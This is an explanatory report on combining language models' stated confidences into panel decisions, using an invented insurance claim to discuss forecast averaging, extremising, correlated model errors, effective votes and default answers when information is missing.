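A model's average stated confidence over many decisions shows how confident that model usually is. In the ten invented claims used earlier to explain calibration, the first model's confidence averaged 0.75, and it was right eight times out of ten. That average doesn't help with any particular claim, but it shows whether a confidence of 0.60 is unusually low for that model.

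The third average covers only the models that chose the winning answer. The table compares it with the average stated confidence for three invented panels. The last column gives the average probability of "not covered" across all five models, assuming that a model with 0.95 confidence in "covered" assigns the remaining 0.05 to "not covered".

| Panel | Average stated confidence | Average among the winners | Average probability of "not covered" |
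|---|---|---|---|
| Five "not covered" at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Three "not covered" at 0.60, two "covered" at 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Three "not covered" at 0.90, two "covered" at 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

The third panel looks nearly certain on either of the first two measures, but it is split three to two, and the majority's answer has an average probability of only 0.56. The average among the winners especially overstates the panel's certainty because it leaves out every model that disagreed.

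When a panel is unanimous, all three columns match. Research on combining forecasts is about the last column, the average probability that several forecasters give to the same event, so its results apply directly when a panel is unanimous but unsure.

The models on a unanimous panel can still differ widely in confidence. Stated confidences of 0.51, 0.51, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.95 also average 0.60, but four of these models are close to guessing and one is close to certain. The high confidence may reflect something the other models missed, or that model may state 0.95 about everything.

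A model of the second kind distorts an average. Suppose the insurer replaces the skiing panel's fifth model, which stated 0.56, with one that states 0.95 on every claim. The average rises from 0.60 to 0.68, although the new model's confidence gives no information about this claim. If the insurer flags unanimous answers with an average below 0.65, it will no longer flag this one. The other four models would have to average less than 0.575 for the panel's average to fall below 0.65. With two such models, the other three would have to average less than 0.45. That can't happen on a yes-or-no question if each model picks the answer it considers more likely, so the rule would never flag anything.

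The median is less sensitive than the average to a model that states 0.95 for every claim. With one such model in the panel, the median moves only from 0.60 to 0.62. Correcting each model's confidence before averaging also helps, since it replaces the constant 0.95 with the model's overall accuracy, but the model still gives the same number for every claim.

### Five calibrated models at 0.60

Now suppose all five models are calibrated and each gives "not covered" a probability of 0.60. The average is 0.60, but whether the insurer should use that probability depends on where the five numbers came from.

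Suppose two models judge whether claims are covered, and half of all claims are. Each model is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated because they have separate evidence. Out of 100 claims, both are right on 36, both are wrong on 16, and they disagree on 48. They agree on 52 claims and are right on 36 of those, or 69%. A confidence of 0.60 is therefore accurate for each model alone but too low when they agree.

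Five such models are all right on 7.8% of claims (0.6⁵) and all wrong on 1.0% (0.4⁵), so a unanimous answer is right about 88% of the time.

The general rule is easiest to derive with odds, which are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.60 is odds of 1.5. Let *π* be the *prior*, the probability of "not covered" before anyone reads the evidence on this claim. By Bayes' theorem, evidence multiplies the prior odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more likely that evidence is if the policy excludes the claim than if it covers it. A calibrated model that starts from the prior and arrives at *p*<sub>i</sub> must have applied the ratio

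$$L_i=\frac{p_i/(1-p_i)}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

When the models' evidence is independent, given the true answer, their ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, where logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds and *P* is the combined probability:

$$\operatorname{logit}(P)=\operatorname{logit}(\pi)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\operatorname{logit}(p_i)-\operatorname{logit}(\pi)\bigr]$$

Each report changes the result only by the difference between its log-odds and the prior's. With a prior of 0.50, logit(*π*) is zero, so each report of 0.60 adds 0.405. Five such reports add 2.03, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The skiing panel's actual confidences, which range from 0.56 to 0.64, give the same result to two decimal places.

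The table applies the rule to five reports of 0.60 under different priors. If all five models used exactly the same evidence and read it the same way, that evidence should count only once, and the combined confidence is 0.60 whatever the prior.

| Prior for "not covered" | Likelihood ratio of each report | Five independent pieces of evidence | One shared piece of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.25 | 0.97 | 0.60 |
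| 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.375 | 0.03 | 0.60 |

With a prior of 0.60, the five reports only repeat it and contain no evidence about this traveller, even though they are unanimous.

The last row shows a stranger result: five models all answer "not covered", yet the insurer should be almost sure that the policy covers the claim. If the insurer refuses 80% of skiing claims, a model that reports 0.60 has evidence that makes refusal less likely, and five separate pieces of such evidence make it very unlikely. A majority vote or an average would still favour "not covered". The extreme result depends on full independence and on every model having started from 0.80. These are strong assumptions, since the models may never have had access to the insurer's refusal rate.

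The philosophers Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) defend this rule in *Updating on the Credences of Others* as a shortcut for people who learn one another's opinions. They trace its simplest form, with a prior of 0.50, to an 1857 article by George Boole. In one example, two friends are each 0.60 confident that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay rather than Paraguay. The rule moves both to 0.69, while averaging would leave them at 0.60, as if neither had learned anything from the other. In another example, adapted from David Christensen, two doctors independently settle on the same dose with confidences of 0.97 and 0.96, and the rule gives 0.998. Averaging would slightly lower the first doctor's confidence, even though the colleague agreed.

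They handle other priors with a "break-even point", the report that counts as no evidence either way. For friends planning a beach day in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time, that point is 0.80. The model that always states 0.95 has a break-even point of 0.95, so its reports add nothing to the sum.

### More than two answers

Another common way to combine forecasts is to average their log odds rather than add them. The average of five identical values is that same value, so five reports of 0.60 stay at 0.60.

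When there are more than two possible answers, averaging log odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. A forum post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, gives an example with three experts and three possible answers. Each expert gives 50% to a different answer and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging the log odds separately for each answer gives each one 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, although one of the answers must be true. Averaging the probabilities gives each answer a third.

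Easwaran and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the probabilities for each answer and then dividing each product by the sum of the products, which also gives a third each here. But their rule needs a probability for every answer, and stated confidence covers only the chosen one. If two models both give three answers probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the rule raises the favourite to 0.64 and lowers the second answer from 0.33 to 0.29. If both models instead gave 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the favourite would rise to 0.67. An insurer that collects only the 0.50 can't tell these cases apart.

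### Why forecasters push averages towards the extremes

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, show more generally than the two-model example that any non-trivial weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. It also lacks sharpness, meaning that it stays too close to the middle. The forecasts must be distinct because if they were always the same, the average would equal each of them and be just as well calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting correct the average by passing it through a flexible curve fitted to past outcomes.

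So an operator can find that every model in the panel is calibrated and still have an average that isn't. The averaging causes this error, so correcting each model separately can't remove it.

Forecasting researchers often correct it by *extremising*, or moving the average closer to 0 or 1. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, used the function

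$$t(p)=\frac{p^{a}}{p^{a}+(1-p)^{a}}$$

which multiplies the log odds by *a*. Values of *a* above 1 make the forecast more extreme.

Their first reason for doing this is that the probability scale has ends. If the best possible forecast is 0.99, an error can push someone's estimate up by no more than 0.01 but down by much more, so random errors pull the mean, but not the median, towards the middle. The effect is small at 0.60, where there is plenty of room for error on both sides.

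The second reason affects the median as well. A forecaster who knows that some information is missing will sensibly move the estimate towards 0.50. That can be right for one person, but if different people lack different information, the group collectively knows more than any of its members. Baron and colleagues conclude that if every forecaster in a group gives 0.60 based on different information, someone who knew all of it should be much more confident.

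They tested the function on 1,973 people's forecasts of international events, using 80 questions with two possible answers each. For each question, they grouped the forecasters by self-rated expertise. The last column here shows the result of applying the best exponent to an average of 0.60.

| Forecasters | Combined by | Best exponent *a* | Brier score before | Brier score after | 0.60 becomes |
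|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 | 0.73 |
| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 | 0.67 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 | 0.78 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 | 0.72 |

The less expert group needed the larger correction, which fits the idea that people who know they are missing more information state their confidence more cautiously. Baron and colleagues chose the exponents and measured the improvement on the same questions. This overstates the gains, but only slightly, because there was only one number to fit.

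The exponents also roughly show how much the forecasters' information overlapped. With a prior of 0.50, five independent reports of 0.60 correspond to an exponent of 5, and five copies of the same report correspond to an exponent of 1. Hundreds of people answered each question, but the best exponents were only about 2 or 3. The forecasters must have had much of the same information, unless overconfidence lowered the exponents.

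Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, also found that a one-parameter correction worked well. Their formula averages the log odds of the forecasts, then moves the result further from 50%. It beat several widely used methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts.

None of this justifies using an exponent of 2.43 on a panel of language models. Baron and colleagues had also seen cases where the best value was below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were much too extreme. Language models' stated confidences could also be much too extreme, and extremising confidences like GPT-6 Sol's on the medical exam would make them worse.

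### When the information is shared

How far to extremise depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, model this by giving each forecaster *i* a set of information *F*<sub>i</sub>. A calibrated report is then the probability of the event given that set. The better of their two benchmarks is the probability given all the sets combined, but the reports alone are usually not enough to compute it. The other, which is attainable, is the probability given the reports themselves.

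If every model has the same file and uses all of it, their combined information is that file, and five reports can't do better than one ideal reader. But Satopää and colleagues count only the information a forecaster actually uses. If one model relies on the hospital invoice and another on the policy wording, their reports can contain different information even though both models received the same documents.

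Easwaran and colleagues suggest giving partly dependent opinions less weight. If someone judges that five such opinions are worth three independent ones, each gets a weight of 3/5 in the sum of log odds. With a prior of 0.50, five reports of 0.60 then combine to 0.77, instead of 0.88 at full weight. They don't offer a formula for finding the weight, and they leave the general treatment of correlated opinions open.

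Rilling (2024) notes in *Neutral Pivoting* that shared information can bias the simple average even when the crowd is large and skilled. The average counts what everyone knows once per person, so shared information can outweigh what only one or two people know.

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, try to separate shared from private information by also asking each person to guess the average of everyone else's estimates. People have to base this guess mostly on what they expect others to know too, so the gap between their own estimates and their guesses is a clue to what their private information adds. Their method, called *pivoting*, uses both numbers to recombine the shared and private information. Palley, in *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared*, reports three experiments, one with controlled information and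 two in real-world settings, in which a simple version of pivoting could significantly outperform the crowd's average.

An insurer could likewise ask each of its models to predict the others' figures. But if the models all received the same file and were told so, each would presumably predict figures close to its own. There would be little or no gap between the two numbers, so pivoting would change the average little or not at all.

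### Five models with the same prompt and file

The skiing panel is close to the shared-evidence case because every model received the same file. If the models had shared the same background knowledge and interpreted the file perfectly, they would have given identical confidences. The spread from 0.56 to 0.64 reflects differences in how they interpreted the file or turned a judgement into a number.

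Satopää and colleagues describe an older way to model forecasts, in which everyone tries to apply the same procedure to the same data and makes many small mistakes. They think this is implausible for human forecasters, but it describes five runs of one model on one prompt fairly well, because those runs differ only in random sampling. Averaging the runs is useful because it cancels some of the noise. But the average only estimates the confidence that this model typically reaches on this file, and more runs only make that estimate more precise.

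Panels of different models are harder to classify. Their developers may have trained them on different texts, so one model may have more background information than another about how insurers sell winter sports cover. But none of that information includes what this traveller bought.

The insurer can partly test whether the models are independent by checking how often they agree. In the earlier example, with half of all claims covered and five independent models each right 60% of the time, all five would agree on only about 9% of claims. If the models agree on nearly every claim where they all state about 0.60, their reports are not independent in this way. They may be using the same evidence, repeating the same prior or making the same mistake.

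Agreement between models that read the same file can still be useful evidence, because each model might have misread it. Easwaran and colleagues illustrate this with two meteorologists who study the same data. Each thinks the data support a probability of rain of either 0.60 or 0.40, and is 75% sure that 0.60 is the correct reading, so each gives rain a probability of 0.55. When they learn that they agree, each becomes 90% sure of that reading, but the probability of rain rises only to 0.58. Adding their log odds for rain directly would give 0.60.

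The same reasoning applies to the skiing claim. Suppose that, without the schedule, a perfect reading of the file would support "not covered" at either two thirds or one half, and each model is 60% sure of the higher figure. Each should then state 0.60. If their reading errors are independent, five such models together can be 88% sure of the higher figure, which raises the probability of "not covered" from 0.60 to 0.65. Adding a hundred more models could not raise it past 0.67, the most the file can support.

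The result is different if the file contains the answer. Easwaran and colleagues use the example of friends working out how to split a restaurant bill. They all see the same bill, and it determines the answer, so only their arithmetic can go wrong. If their errors are independent, each friend's agreement counts as separate evidence. Likewise, if the schedule were in the file and each model stated 0.60 only because it might have misread a table, five independent readings with a prior of 0.50 would justify a confidence of 0.88.

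Five models can therefore report the same confidences, and so the same average, whether the schedule is hard to read or missing. If it is hard to read, a unanimous 0.60 may justify a combined confidence of 0.88, but if it is missing, the combined confidence should stay close to 0.60. Extremising works because the group collectively has information that its individual members lack, and no model on the skiing panel has the schedule. An insurer that extremised the panel's 0.60 could raise the confidence in an uninformed refusal above its acceptance threshold.

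Baron and colleagues also suggested asking forecasters how likely they would be to answer correctly if they had all the available information. The difference between that answer and their ordinary confidence might show how much information they think they lack. The researchers expected answers to this question to be noisier than ordinary confidence ratings, because forecasters have to judge what information exists as well as what it would show.

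### Reading the average

It is safest to read average stated confidence literally, as how strongly the panel's members favour their own answers on average, on whatever scale they use. When a panel of calibrated members is given one file and answers unanimously, the average is also a reasonable first estimate of how strongly the file supports the answer. The average alone doesn't give the probability that the panel is right, because that also depends on the prior and the overlap in evidence. In the worked cases, that probability ranged from 0.03 to 0.97 for five calibrated reports of 0.60.

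Language models' overconfidence makes the average too high, while averaging confidences based on separate evidence tends to make it too low. The two errors may partly cancel, but the confidences alone are not enough to determine the net effect.

The insurer can measure how often the panel is right at a given average by treating the average as a score and checking it against outcomes, as it would for a single model. Suppose the panel was unanimous on 200 past claims with an average between 0.55 and 0.65, and was right on 124 of them, or 62%. The 95% interval, from about 55% to 68%, is consistent with the models sharing one body of evidence and rules out the 88% expected from five independent reports. For this panel, on claims like these, a unanimous answer with an average of about 0.60 has roughly a 62% chance of being right. The insurer should count split panels separately, since a three-to-two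 vote can have the same average and a very different accuracy rate.

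## What agreement between models adds, and when it misleads

Agreement among a panel of models is informative only if some of them can be wrong when others are right. Five models that always make the same mistakes tell us no more than one, and cost five times as much to run. Real panels fall between that extreme and full independence, and several studies from 2026 measure how much their models' errors overlap.

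### The case for agreement

The argument for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, every juror is right with the same probability above one half, and the jurors' errors are independent. A majority vote is then right more often than a single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. With five models that are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

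$$P=10p^3(1-p)^2+5p^4(1-p)+p^5$$

If each model is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time, and a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. The theorem also implies that the majority is less accurate than a single model when each model is right less than half the time. If each is right 40% of the time on some type of claim, the majority is right 32% of the time, and adding more models lowers that figure further.

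Real panels of models are more accurate when they agree. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), four models from different developers each solved the same problems once, without seeing one another's work. The table shows four of the question sets. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Questions | Most common answer right | Panel unanimous | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
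| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |
| GPQA (science) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |

On every question set, unanimous answers were more accurate than the panel's answers overall, but their accuracy depended heavily on the questions. An operator who tested a panel on maths and then used it on MMLU-Pro would have expected almost no errors among the unanimous answers, but 30% of them would have been wrong.

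Disagreement is also useful, because it can expose an error that one model repeats with full confidence. This is the idea behind the MIT work that MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* described in March 2026. The paper itself, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measures how similar in meaning a model's answers are to each other and to the answers of other models. The score is the difference:

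$$\text{gap}=\text{average similarity to its own answers}-\text{average similarity to other models' answers}$$

If a model gives the same answer ten times, the similarity among its answers is 1, and checking consistency alone reveals no problem. If the other models' answers have an average similarity of 0.3 to that answer, the gap between the two similarities is 0.7.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested this on five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarising. Among the 5% of answers where a model was most self-consistent, the wrong ones had a significantly larger gap than the right ones. Adding the gap to self-consistency ranked answers better than self-consistency alone, with ten samples in total either way. The method worked best when the comparison models came from different companies and when questions had a single right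 answer.

The gap detects an error only when some other model gives a different answer. If all the models give the same wrong answer, the gap is close to zero and the answer looks safe. So the gap can't show whether the models are wrong about the skiing claim, where all five answer "not covered".

### How many independent votes a panel contains

A simple formula puts a number on the dependence between models. Score each model 1 on a case it gets wrong and 0 on a case it gets right. The share of the panel that is wrong then varies from case to case. If the *n* models' errors are independent and each score has variance σ², the variance of that share is σ²/*n*. If the errors of every pair of models have correlation *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The *effective number of votes* is the size of an independent panel that would have the same variance:

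$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

For nine judges with an error correlation of 0.44, the effective number of independent judges is 9/4.52, or 1.99. Adding more judges hardly helps, because this number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which here is about 2.3.

The 0.44 comes from Kohli (2026). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven developers on a benchmark where the judge picks the better of two replies. In the paper's main test, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right label was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between the models' errors on that test was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. Two similar tests gave 2.35 and 2.48. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made the errors slightly more correlated.

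Some of this correlation comes only from certain questions being hard for everyone. Kohli estimated that ten people drawn at random from the annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, even though the estimate treats each person's label on a question as a separate draw. It is therefore normal for a panel to count as fewer votes than it has members, but the models' count was about half the people's.

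On the main test, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas a simulation with independent votes predicted about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. If their votes had been independent, the expected error rate on unanimous items would have been about 0.02%. The nine judges' agreement was about as reliable as agreement between two independent judges with the same average error rate (32.5%), who would be wrong on about 10% of the items they agreed on if their mistakes fell evenly on the two wrong labels. Some of the 29 errors may be debatable, since the test deliberately included items that had divided the human annotators.

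Liu's model of panels gives the accuracy of a unanimous panel, which can't be calculated from the effective number of votes alone because that number describes the variance of the vote. The model assumes that each case has its own difficulty, drawn from a beta distribution, and that the AI models err independently given that difficulty. The spread of difficulty is set to produce the measured correlation. The table applies this method to five AI models answering yes-or-no questions. The correlation of 0.47 is Liu's average for AI models from different families, and 0.68 is the average for repeated runs of one AI model.

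| Error correlation | Effective votes | Unanimous (each model 60% accurate) | Right when unanimous (each 60% accurate) | Right when unanimous (each 80% accurate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 9% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 0.20 | 2.8 | 24% | 76% | 98% |
| 0.47 | 1.7 | 48% | 68% | 92% |
| 0.68 | 1.3 | 68% | 64% | 87% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 60% | 80% |

When models' errors are correlated, unanimous answers are more common but less informative. If each model in the skiing panel is right 60% of the time on such claims, and their errors correlate as Liu's did, a unanimous answer has about a 68% chance of being right. That is only slightly better than one model's 60%, and well below the 88% for a unanimous answer from five models with independent errors.

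### Wrong answers that several models share

On GPQA, Liu's four models all gave the same answer to 26 of the 198 questions. Six of those 26 answers (23%) were marked wrong, which is 3% of all the questions.

Liu inspected all six. Two were correct answers in a format the marking script didn't accept. Each of the other four came from a convention or assumption the models shared. In one chemistry question, all four models gave an energy as 1,900 kJ/mol, the usual textbook unit, while the answer key had 11.44 kJ per gram. In another, they identified the right product but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure. In a physics question, they all matched an absorption line to the well-known 21 cm line of hydrogen and answered accordingly, but the answer in the key was the cold atomic interstellar medium. In the last, they made the same assumption about how a particle accelerator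 works and counted 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

The first error is fairly mild because it gives the same quantity in another unit. If all four are real errors, the error rate among the unanimous answers is 15% (95% interval about 6% to 34%). Insurance models could easily share a convention too. If all five models judging the skiing claim treat a customer as having only the standard cover unless a document shows otherwise, they will all refuse the claim for the same reason.

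A panel is unanimously wrong only when every model gives the same wrong answer. On open-ended maths problems, models can give different wrong answers, which makes unanimous errors less likely. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so models that are wrong always agree. Unanimous error rates from maths benchmarks therefore likely understate the risk in yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a policy covers a claim.

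Models often choose the same wrong answer, even when several are available. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 legal questions with four options each. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This figure may overstate the overlap, because a question that only one model missed would count as perfect agreement if the average includes it.

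A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions. The average model was right on 74.6%, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. Because the vote beat the average model by almost ten points, Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is slightly too strong. But an operator who already knows which model is best gains nothing from adding the 14 weaker ones to a vote.

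Two of the ten hardest questions in that benchmark asked about a 2014 resolution whose text wasn't in the prompt. No model got the first question right, and only one got the second right. This is similar to the skiing claim, except that nobody asked these models for their confidence, so we can't tell whether they were unsure.

Models from different companies also share errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. On the 14 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed, they chose the same wrong option 10 times (71%), compared with the 38% expected from their general letter preferences. The result for Claude Haiku 4.5 was similar. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on 6 of 12 questions, which could be chance. The answer key seems to be wrong for some GPQA questions, so a few of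 these shared errors may have been correct answers.

Choosing models from different developers should reduce shared error, but perhaps not by much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for how often two models are both wrong, where *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> are their error rates:

$$P(\text{both wrong})=e_1e_2+r\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

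If two models are each wrong on 20% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8% of cases. That share falls to 8.2% if the correlation drops to 0.26, or to 6.8% if the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model's error rate drops to 15%.

Gorbett and colleagues found much the same when they used probes to read true-or-false judgements from the activations of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. In Kohli's study, each of the three most correlated pairs of judges combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An operator choosing a panel should probably consider a model's accuracy before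 its developer.

Finding shared errors is difficult without cases whose outcome is known. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) estimates each model's reliability purely from how the models agree and disagree. This works well for weighting votes, but the method has to leave out unanimous questions because they contain no information about which model to trust.

Gorbett and colleagues get slightly further by asking models about both a statement and its opposite. If two models both accept "the policy covers this claim" and "the policy does not cover this claim", they must have made a shared error, and an operator can count it without knowing which statement is true. In their example, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check finds those 6 but misses the other 4, where both models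 accept the false statement and reject the true one, because these look the same as correct agreement.

### Repeated runs of one model

Five runs of one model are easier to arrange than five different models, but they make a weaker panel. Liu found an average error correlation of 0.68 between repeated runs of one model, 0.52 between different models from one family, and 0.47 between models from different families. Most of the reduction came from using different models, and comparatively little from using different families. On 30 problems from AIME, an American school maths competition, a majority vote of 32 runs of one model got 43.3% right, while four different models with one run each got 70.0%.

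In Ding's main audit, participants in a graduate computer science course drew 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family, 265,000 in total, on GPQA and AIME. A model's most common answer was more likely to be right when more of its answers agreed, but the correlation ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. In 77% of the GPQA cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, yet the most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers but was no less accurate.

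Ding also compared this kind of agreement with stated confidence on 50 GPQA questions. Agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, and stated confidence had 0.21, but with so few questions the difference could easily be due to chance.

The confident errors seem to arise simply because a model has a stable preference for one wrong answer to a question. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. They estimated the preference from other sets of runs on the same question, then simulated independent draws from it. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement behind wrong answers on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. In five open models, it reproduced practically all of it. Running such a model more times therefore doesn't test whether its preferred answer is right.

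Changing the presentation between runs is a somewhat better test than repeating the same prompt. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, reversed the order of the options in 1,700 multiple-choice questions. GPT-6.1-sol changed its choice on 170 of them, although its total of right answers rose by only six. The study also covered twelve models designed to pick from a list of options. When given the same request eight times, these models made the same choice every time on 92% to 100% of the questions. But when the options appeared in eight different orders, 23% to 64% of the answers that were right at first turned wrong at least once. Reordering doesn't remove shared error, though. Jev, the commercial model that these twelve imitate, was often wrong even when it gave the same answer in all eight orders.

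Repeated runs can be better for ranking one model's answers by reliability, although different models are better for finding the right answer. On the same AIME problems, Liu found that agreement among runs of one model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than agreement among different models did for their answers, with an AUROC 0.10 to 0.13 higher.

### How often a panel is unanimous but unsure

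The studies so far mostly measured agreement without stated confidence, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study by the fact-checking platform Lenz, recorded both. Five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judged claims that users had submitted to the platform. Each model could search the web and chose one of five verdicts, from "True" to "False", with a confidence from 1 to 10. All five models chose the same verdict on 365 (37%) of the 997 claims with a full set of verdicts.

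The models were rarely unsure. They gave 76% of their answers a confidence of 9 or 10, and only about 3% a confidence of 6 or less. The panel usually disagreed when a model was unsure, splitting on 86% of the 149 claims where at least one model stated 6 or less.

A panel's average confidence can be below 7 only if at least one model's rating is 6 or less. That was true of only 149 claims, and the panel was unanimous on about 21 of them. The panel was therefore unanimous with an average below 7 on at most 2% of all claims.

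The true figure is probably much lower. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of 1 on 24 claims, always with a verdict of "True" or "False", and never stated a confidence from 2 to 7, so it may have misread the scale on those 24 claims. The published totals imply that between 10 and 19 of them were unanimous, which would account for around half or more of the 21. Even with Gemini at 1, the five-model average falls below 7 only if the other four models average less than 8.5.

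An insurer's panel could behave differently from Lenz's, because Lenz's models could look up missing facts, while a model with a closed claim file can't. Lenz's models also chose among five verdicts, which makes unanimity harder to reach than with two. On 40% of the statements they checked, their verdicts differed by only one step, such as "True" against "Mostly True". If the models could choose only "covered" or "not covered", some of those panels might have been unanimous, including some of the unsure ones. Lenz had no verified answers, so we can't tell from the study how often its unanimous panels were right, whether they were sure or not.

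A rule that flags only 2% of decisions creates little extra work for an operator. But flags could be this rare because the models stay confident when a fact is missing, and the rule would then miss most of the cases it is meant to catch. A floor of 0.65 taken from another panel would miss even more if the new panel's members, like Lenz's, hardly ever state a confidence below 0.70.

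## Why unanimous low-confidence answers can mean missing information

The skiing claim depends entirely on whether the traveller bought the winter sports option. A model without her schedule can only estimate how likely that is, so its confidence in a refusal should be

$$P(\text{not covered}\mid\text{file})=1\times P(\text{no option}\mid\text{file})+0\times P(\text{option}\mid\text{file})$$

which is just the chance that she went without the option. If a model expects 60% of travellers like her to do so, it should answer "not covered" with a confidence of 0.60.

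"Not covered" is then the model's *default answer*, which it gives when nothing in the file settles the question. Models trained on similar texts probably make similar estimates of what travellers buy, so they will tend to choose the same default. Many travellers do buy the option, so a reasonably calibrated model will state low confidence. The models therefore tend to agree with low confidence, even though none of them has any evidence about what this traveller chose.

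Whether models agree at low confidence depends on how strongly they expect one answer when information is missing. The skiing panel's confidences have a standard deviation of about 0.03. If five models' estimates are normally distributed around 0.60 with that spread, all five will favour "not covered" more than 99% of the time. Around 0.55 they will be unanimous 78% of the time, and around 0.52 only 23%. If 95% of travellers go without the option, the panel will refuse the claim at about 0.95 and no confidence floor will flag it, although the schedule is still missing. Low-confidence unanimity can therefore reveal missing information only when the default answer is uncertain. Those gaps are at least the more dangerous ones, since a default with a 0.60 chance of being right is wrong eight times as often as one with a 0.95 chance.

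Models can fall back on a default answer when the deciding information is missing. In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, Khan and T (2026) tested Laya, a small model that reads a text and picks from a list of options. When they removed the passage that decided the question and left only office boilerplate, Laya picked the same option in 71% to 98% of cases, depending on the question. Its average confidence was 0.57 with or without the passage. Two retrained versions of Laya had different defaults from the original, so a panel of all three could split on a document without the deciding passage. The results show that answers can converge without any fall in confidence, although Laya isn't a chat model and its confidence is a computed probability, not a stated one.

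In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five larger open models 142 factual questions after removing the person or thing each question was about, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined 34% of the time and otherwise guessed. They hedged 27% of their wrong guesses, compared with 22% of their wrong answers to the complete questions, a difference that could be due to chance. In a separate test, the models filled in a pronoun for a doctor, engineer, nurse or teacher. Whenever they chose "he" or "she", they followed the stereotype for the job, so models from different developers can share a default.

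### Dementia or depression

Neither of those studies collected stated confidence. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) did, and it comes closest to testing the whole mechanism. It used 45 invented patients with memory problems. For each one, the model had to choose between Alzheimer's-type decline and cognitive problems related to depression, state its confidence from 0 to 100, and say whether it needed more information.

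The cases covered five levels of evidence, from strongly favouring Alzheimer's to strongly favouring depression, with balanced cases in the middle. At each level, some cases were clear, some contained conflicting signs, and some lacked useful facts such as cognitive test results or a relative's account. Each of the 15 combinations had three cases, and each case was run with three wordings of the prompt, for a total of 135 trials. The main model was GPT-4.1 nano, and its average confidence was as follows.

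| Evidence | Clear | Conflicting | Facts missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for Alzheimer's | 85.0% | 81.1% | 77.8% |
| Moderate for Alzheimer's | 85.0% | 72.8% | 68.9% |
| Balanced | 70.0% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
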